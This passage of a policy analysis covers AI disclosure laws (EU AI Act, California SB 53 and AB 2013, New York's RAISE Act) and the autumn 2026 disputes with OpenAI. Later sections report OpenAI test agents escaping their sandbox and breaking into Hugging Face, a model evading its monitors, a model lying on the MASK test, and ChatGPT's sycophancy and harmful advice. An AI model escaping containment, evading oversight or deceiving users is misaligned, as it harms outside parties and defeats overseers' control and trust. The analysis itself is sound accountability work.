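These figures predate HTI-1's deadline, so they don't show whether the cards led to more checking. They show that poorer hospitals lose most from the repeal, because those that can't test a sepsis alert themselves have to rely on what the developer tells them. A wealthy hospital with its own data scientists can run that test and may hardly need the developer's card.

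Intermediaries also use material from sources other than developers. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the government's records and published a second set in October 2026. The records showed that in the pilot's first three months, Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without telling the public. The demands concerned problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

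In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software hadn't (22 of every 38). The software may have been right to pass doubtful cases to a human, so this isn't necessarily an error rate. But patients and doctors can see from it that a request the software doesn't approve has a better than even chance of being approved by a clinician, so the review is worth having. A model card written before launch couldn't have included this figure, because it depends on what reviewers did with the software's output.

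Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and record how often staff override each tool. The contract clause lets the hospital's committee see the developer's claims, and the committee can check those claims against the override records. Hospitals could save each other a lot of work by sharing both, but a contract that entitles a hospital to the developer's information doesn't automatically allow the hospital to share it.

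## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Small clinics and job applicants whose CVs an AI system has scored usually can't bargain for a developer's test results. They depend on what developers publish voluntarily or are legally required to disclose.

The EU and California have the most detailed rules. EU law mostly requires developers to provide documents to regulators and business customers, while California's laws mostly require disclosure to the public. Several of the rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, measured in arithmetic operations.

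| Law | Who must disclose | What | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 | Developers of high-risk systems, such as CV-screening tools | A technical file | Regulators | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; a summary of the training data | Regulators on request; those companies; the public | From the model's release; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | The same |
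| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with the most powerful models, usually above 10²⁵ operations | A Safety and Security Model Report | The EU's AI Office | By the model's release | The same, for breaching the Act itself |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A short transparency report | The public | By the model's release, since 1 January 2026 | None in SB 53 |
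| California SB 53, extra duties | The same developers, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries of risk assessments; a safety framework; summaries on internal use | The public, except that the last go to a state agency | By release; reviewed yearly; every three months | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | A summary of the training data | The public | By release, since 1 January 2026 | Left to other laws |

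### The EU's technical file

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to write a technical file before the system goes on sale, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists nine items for the file:

1. A general description, including the intended purpose, the version, the hardware and the instructions for use.
2. How the developer built the system: the design choices, the training data, the test procedures, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
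3. How the system performs and how people can control it, including its accuracy for particular groups and the unintended results that the developer can foresee.
4. Why the chosen measures of performance suit this system.
5. How the developer manages risks.
6. Changes over the system's lifetime.
7. The technical standards that the developer applied.
8. The declaration of conformity, in which the developer states that the system meets the Act's requirements.
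9. The plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Item 2 calls for "datasheets" on the training data where relevant, so the voluntary format that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 is now partly law. A company that reports only an AUC when advertising a sepsis alert might struggle to satisfy item 4.

The file is thorough, but few people will read it. The developer of a CV tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to look at the file before the tool goes on sale. Regulators can ask for it later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, notes that the Act requires developers to keep their documentation for ten years. Deployers get the instructions for use under Article 13. The public can look up most high-risk systems in an EU database, and according to Mayer Brown, developers must also register systems for which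 they claim an exemption. A journalist could use those entries to find companies that describe a ranking tool as "preparatory" work.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to its preamble, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise and assess compliance were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment also simplifies documentation for small companies and for "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown the small-business category.

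The delay will last longer for some systems than these dates suggest. As Mayer Brown explains, the rules apply to a system in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could buy a CV tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the developer writing a technical file. The developer would also have a reason to avoid major improvements, since a significant redesign would bring the tool under the rules.

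### EU documents for general-purpose models

The amendment did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or audio.

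Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires two sets of documents. Under Annex XI, the first set covers the model's design and size, the training method, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power and energy used. Regulators can request it. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must add its test methods and results, including any deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

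The second set is for companies that build on the model, such as the phone company with its customer-service agent. Annex XII requires it to include the model's intended tasks, the rules on acceptable use, the licence, the longest input the model accepts, and the type and source of the training data. Annex XII doesn't list test results, but Article 53 says the information must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. That is hard to do without test results, but the phone company may have to persuade a much larger supplier to share them.

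Under the EU AI Act, the public gets only a summary of the training data, which follows a template from the AI Office. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

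The Code's Model Documentation Form combines the two annexes in one questionnaire. It shows whether each answer is for the AI Office, national regulators or companies that build on the model, so a developer can fill in one form and give each reader the relevant part.

The Code's Safety and Security Model Report resembles a system card written for a regulator. In it, the developer describes how the model behaves, what the tests found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Outsiders lacked this information when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which leaves developers less room to pick flattering examples.

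The Code also commits signatories to using outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified experts. Signatories promise to publish a summary of the full report, but only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### California's transparency report

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

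Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must contain the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These items can be stated briefly, and none of them is a test result.

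Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

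SB 53 therefore doesn't require any developer to report how often its model makes up facts, gives bad medical advice or obeys instructions hidden in an email, which are the results the phone company would care about most.

A system card counts as the transparency report under SB 53 if it contains the required information, so the largest developers had little new to write. The deadline is a bigger change, because developers must publish the report by the time they release the model. The law exempts access that a developer gives mainly for building or evaluating a model, but that would hardly cover a public "preview" like Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If Google again released a model weeks before its card, and the model was above the law's threshold, Google would probably be breaking the law.

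The public learns much less about models that developers use only internally. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it never releases. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these summaries.

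Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

### The framework, redactions and penalties

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten topics, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. The developer must review the framework every year. It can relax its own rules, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

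Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can often leave an awkward detail out of the summary instead of redacting it, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing.

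SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier developer's models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers statements made outside transparency reports, so a chief executive could break it in an interview. The AI Act's fines for misleading information mainly apply to what companies tell regulators.

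Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and lies about its risks would break the law but not face this penalty. The maximum is low even for large companies. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

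The attorney general also can't easily detect a false summary by reading it. The law therefore prohibits retaliation against employees who assess these risks and report a violation to the attorney general.

It can be hard even to tell which companies the law covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Newer models have probably passed 10²⁶ too, but companies disclose little about computing power, so outsiders have to guess. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, considering whether outsiders can check if a company is covered.

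### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, began as a tougher bill but ended up close to SB 53. According to CSIS, the final version uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Lawmakers removed compulsory outside evaluations after fierce opposition, and also removed whistleblower protections. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

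Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, has the same reporting deadlines as California's law but requires outside evaluation. In California, a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider took part in the evaluation. The Illinois requirement could benefit people elsewhere, because developers usually release the same model in every state and may not want to run separate assessments.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States without the staff or legal power to demand their own reports could then read New York's.

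### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws with a federal one. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, the president signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, with a proposal to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. SB 53 remains in force because an executive order can't repeal a state law.

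The main proposal for pre-emption is the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it is still a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that a rival proposal, an updated FRONTIER Act, would set a "federal floor". A floor normally sets a minimum that states can exceed.

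Federal agencies have so far relied on voluntary access. An order in June 2026 set up a scheme that lets companies give the government access to examine models before release, and CSIS lists five developers with evaluation agreements. This may help officials spot dangers, but it doesn't give the public any documents. In healthcare, the government has repealed a requirement to disclose model cards in health-record software.

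In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, and emergency shutdowns. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and Hashim and colleagues reported that week that the state had proposed shutdowns and independent monitors.

California lawmakers introduced two bills on 7 December, according to Newsweek. AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to large frontier developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, with independent checks of the figures. Neither bill is law. New California laws usually take effect the following January, according to *California State Politics AI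 Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). An urgent bill can take effect sooner if it passes with a two-thirds vote.

### Why require disclosure instead of setting standards?

SB 53 mostly requires developers to write down what they do. A prescriptive law would instead set results that a model must achieve, such as resisting 95% of attacks in a named test. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

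Safety tests go out of date quickly, which supports this argument. OpenAI retired two of its prompt injection tests when models got close to perfect scores. If a law had named those tests as the standard for release, nearly every new model would now pass, and lawmakers would have to amend the law to make it useful again.

Disclosure can also inform later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they say.

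The "verify" half of this approach is still weak in California. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing, and the state receives mostly developers' own summaries. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that implements the law. The argument may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

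Disclosure requirements are also easier to pass than stricter rules. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and CSIS observes that the heaviest state proposals have failed while those close to existing industry practice have passed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. That limits what the law adds, but the law does make it harder for a company to abandon those practices when a competitor is about to release a better model.

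### Do the documents only record intentions?

Critics object that a developer can satisfy a disclosure law without making its model safer. Moses complains that developers mostly write the existing disclosures themselves and that no law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. In principle, a company could publish a framework with weak safeguards, follow it exactly and legally release a dangerous model.

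SB 53 makes a company's safety framework legally binding, so a company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test has broken the law. But the company also chooses how precise its promises are. Anyone with the test score can check a promise such as "we will not release a model that scores above 60 on this test without a biology filter", whereas almost any action would satisfy "we will apply appropriate safeguards". The penalty therefore gives lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, which tells readers less.

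EU law is less open to this objection because the documents it requires are supposed to prove that a developer has met separate duties. The developer of a CV tool must describe its risks and also reduce them to an acceptable level. The word "acceptable" is vague too, but a regulator can disagree with the developer about what it means.

Lawmakers could also require reports to state the exact version tested, the number of trials, the margin of error and which safeguards were switched on, without prescribing how to build a model. The voluntary STREAM standard already covers these details for biological and chemical tests. Such requirements would stay useful much longer than a pass mark. They would also suit narrow tools such as sepsis alerts, where statisticians have known for decades which figures a buyer needs.

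### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The main constitutional test of AI disclosure in the US concerns AB 2013, a separate California law. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data before release. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to companies of any size and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It sets no penalty, but the state can probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

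xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI makes three main claims:

- The law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
- The law is too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose.
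- By destroying trade secrets, the state would be taking property unconstitutionally.

The free-speech claim depends heavily on which test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is closely fitted to it. California says the summaries are factual information about a product, like much ordinary labelling, and should face a more lenient test. The Knight Institute exists to defend free speech, but its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure. It argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that transparency laws can break that monopoly.

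Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied an intermediate test and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he only refused emergency relief and didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

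The summaries published so far weaken both xAI's and California's arguments. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and data from users. xAI's also names broad groups, including public internet data. xAI argues that even a partial list could help rivals decide what to collect, but rivals could have guessed most of what these summaries contain. California says the law helps people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, which is difficult with descriptions this general. An illustrator couldn't use xAI's summary to find out whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing.

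xAI's trade-secret claim would be stronger if California demanded more detail. A ranked list of sources with the exact amount taken from each would tell a competitor much more than "public internet data", and it would also tell the illustrator much more. The state's lawyers defend the law partly by saying that it requires only high-level descriptions, so a victory on that ground might leave California with a secure law and uninformative summaries.

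A ruling in another case from the same appeals court may matter more for SB 53. In November, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and on financial risks from climate change. A training-data summary looks more like the emissions reports the court allowed, because it concerns facts about what the company did. Assessing catastrophic risk involves more prediction and opinion, so a company that wanted to challenge SB 53 would probably challenge the requirement to assess it first.

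## What happens when a document is missing, wrong or not followed?

A disclosure law makes a difference only if somebody notices a missing or false statement and can do something about it. This takes four things: a specific statement, someone able to compare it with what happened, a body entitled to demand an answer, and a consequence. They work as a chain, because a break at any point can let a developer off. Here is the chain for an employer that uses the invented CV-screening tool:

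| Link | When it holds | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | The employer tells applicants that a recruiter reads every CV before rejecting it. | The employer says only that it "values human judgement". |
| Someone able to compare | An auditor searches the logs for CVs that nobody opened. | The employer keeps no logs, or shows them to nobody. |
| A body entitled to demand an answer | A regulator orders the employer to explain. | Applicants can complain, but the employer doesn't have to reply. |
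| A consequence | The employer pays a fine or has to reconsider the applications. | The fine is smaller than the cost of reading the CVs. |

In autumn 2026, three disputes over OpenAI tested this chain in the United States. None had produced a judgment by the end of November, so the claims below remain allegations.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company released in May as the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. The framework covers severe risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, and describes risk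 tiers numbered 1 to 3.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they "follow through".

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. Its system cards rate models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" risk for hacking and for biology and chemistry. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level. OpenAI says the newer framework explains how these practices fit particular legal requirements.

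The wording of the governance framework makes the accusation harder to prove than it first appears. OpenAI set out no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory", and it also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It promises to review the tiers when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish the tier itself. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers privately and published enough detail.

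Readers can also work out at least one of the missing tiers. A model is in Tier 3 for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. This is close to the older framework's definition of "Critical", so readers of the Astra card miss little information about hacking without the tier number.

Loss of control is a more serious gap. The Preparedness Framework covers one part of it, AI that improves itself, but according to the Midas Project, it doesn't assess loss of control as a whole. The governance framework lists the ability to "reliably evade detection" as one sign of a Tier 2 model. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks this is reliable enough for Tier 2, or whether it considered the question.

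California could also make its case without the tiers. SB 53 requires OpenAI to assess and summarise catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's control, so the state would only have to show that the summary for this risk was missing. OpenAI might reply that the card's many tests of obedience and evasion are the summary.

Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, and the office has not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over the missing tiers. At the end of September, it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information from OpenAI about a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in. It also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

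OpenAI had defined the tiers precisely but had been vague about publishing them. The Midas Project needed only public documents to see that the tiers were absent. As a nonprofit, it could accuse OpenAI but couldn't make the company explain itself, and OpenAI replied without giving the tiers.

In July, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. Johnston thought that they had, on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" but didn't answer the question.

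### California's lawsuit over the July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements by businesses, and that its testing was a public nuisance, roughly a danger to the public at large (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

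Neither claim depends on SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law. It requires developers to publish reports when they release a model, and these models were still in testing. California officials also said the break-in didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes with mass casualties or enormous damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in 2024 when he vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047.

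OpenAI agrees that the law has a gap. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not cover California's allegation that OpenAI's agents also took over some of OpenAI's own critical systems, because those systems don't belong to a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that bypass internal security.

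The company also has a commercial interest in these changes, though the proposal may still be a good one. Fortune (2026) reported the company's statement that its new safeguards for testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors.

In the lawsuit, the state argues that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists several ways in which it says the company's conduct differed from its words:

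- OpenAI said it tested models in secure environments, but it used one with exploitable flaws.
- It promised constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- It deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards of its public models when it trains and experiments with new ones.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.

The third, testing without safeguards, is weaker evidence of deception than the others because OpenAI's system cards openly describe such tests. It would be misleading only if OpenAI had led people to believe the safeguards were in place during testing, though it does make a secure test environment more important.

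OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's, which supports his point about the industry. But this doesn't answer the claim about misleading statements. If every lab knew that such models were hard to contain, OpenAI had less excuse for telling the public that it had them under control.

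The outcome may depend on exactly what OpenAI wrote. The governance framework, published two months before the break-in, contains the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," which means that models run in a closed environment with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI could say that this was true even though the sandbox had a hole in it. A promise of "constant oversight" is much riskier for a company, since a court can ask who was watching that weekend. California will have an easier case if it can point to statements that the controls worked, and not only that they existed.

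The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement, so a developer that had published nothing about its testing could still face it if its agents attacked someone.

Before July, no outsider could have compared OpenAI's assurances with its conduct, because the tests took place inside the company. The victim was the first outsider to notice a problem, so the second link failed until it was too late to prevent the attack.

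California and OpenAI disagree about how well the company has cooperated with the state. California has the power to issue subpoenas, but it says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, notes that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

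If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to pay civil penalties. That would be a much stronger consequence than anything that has followed from the missing tiers.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had brought a similar case in June. Texas followed on 23 October, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*.

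In cases like these, a company's own publications are unusually solid evidence. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", because it hasn't yet proved what happened inside the company or in users' conversations.

In its complaint, Florida contrasts these statements with tests by outsiders, two of which PPC Land describes. In a 2025 study, chatbots including ChatGPT made errors or misrepresented the news in response to about 45% of questions about world events. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Neither figure proves much alone, because the first covers several chatbots and the second doesn't show how often "yes" was the wrong answer. Florida has better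 evidence in OpenAI's admission, in April 2025, that its GPT-4o model had become too agreeable. That statement concerned the product itself, and the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

OpenAI can also use its documents in its defence. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company listed parental controls, break reminders, and models adapted to younger users, and added that "no system can be perfect". It also says that outside experts review its policies and ChatGPT's behaviour, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission.

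OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and all the states' allegations may concern earlier events, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) points out. Neither a test of the new product nor a tragedy involving the old one would show how safe the other is. But Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

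Common Sense Media could check this because anyone can open ChatGPT and try it. The second link is therefore much stronger than in California's case, where the conduct happened in private tests. But outsiders still can't see everything. Laura Zimmerman, who leads the group's research on young people and AI, questioned OpenAI's figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT, partly because the company may not know which users are teenagers.

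A statement that one model is safer than another is hard to disprove and gives readers little information. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says the model applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently" than its predecessor. A parent who reads this claim as a promise that the product is safe for a child would be mistaken, and a court might have to decide whether OpenAI encouraged the mistake.

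Detailed test results can help both sides. In the GPT-5 addendum, for example, the share of rule-breaking answers in the mental health test fell from 73% to 7%. A state could cite the first figure as evidence that OpenAI had sold an unsafe product, while OpenAI could use the drop to show that it looked for the problem, fixed it and told the public. The state would then ask when OpenAI first knew about the problem, and OpenAI would point out that it had chosen unusually hard cases.

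If OpenAI warned of a risk before someone got hurt, it can argue in court that users knew about it, but the warning also proves that OpenAI knew. A judge would probably want to know where the warning appeared. A sentence deep in a system card informs researchers, but hardly any teenagers or parents will have read it, so it would be a poor defence against a claim that OpenAI misled consumers.

Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, approval of new models by a court-appointed expert, and a ruling that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is personally liable. If a court counted each misled customer as one violation, the penalty for 100 customers could reach $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. AsiaOne reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures after nearly every state sued it over social media.

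The eight states that sued in October may also have had political motives. Seven of them have Republican attorneys general, and Ken Paxton of Texas was running for the Senate. This might help explain why they sued when they did, but it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

### Does accountability teach developers to write less?

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out its risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a document containing those tiers. If companies can get into trouble only for specific promises, their lawyers will recommend making fewer of them.

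xAI learned this the hard way. In August 2025 it published an unusually precise rule, described by Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the Midas Project. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because the rule contained a number. Had xAI promised only to "take honesty seriously", it would have been much harder to criticise.

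Vaguer rules have protected other companies. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, an increase most people would call material. Google replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had done additional tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model, but the framework's wording is vague enough for Google to dispute that new evaluations were required.

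OpenAI made a similar argument that month about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that the model's "High" rating for hacking should have triggered extra safeguards against misbehaviour. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the Preparedness Framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it didn't believe this one could. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, but OpenAI had written the rule and only its interpretation counted before release.

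Developers can also keep their detailed promises out of the legally binding document. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is much more detailed than the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53. Gallagher complains that the framework defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. OpenAI also has a voluntary document and a legal one, but the legal one refers to the voluntary one and describes the two together as OpenAI's practice.

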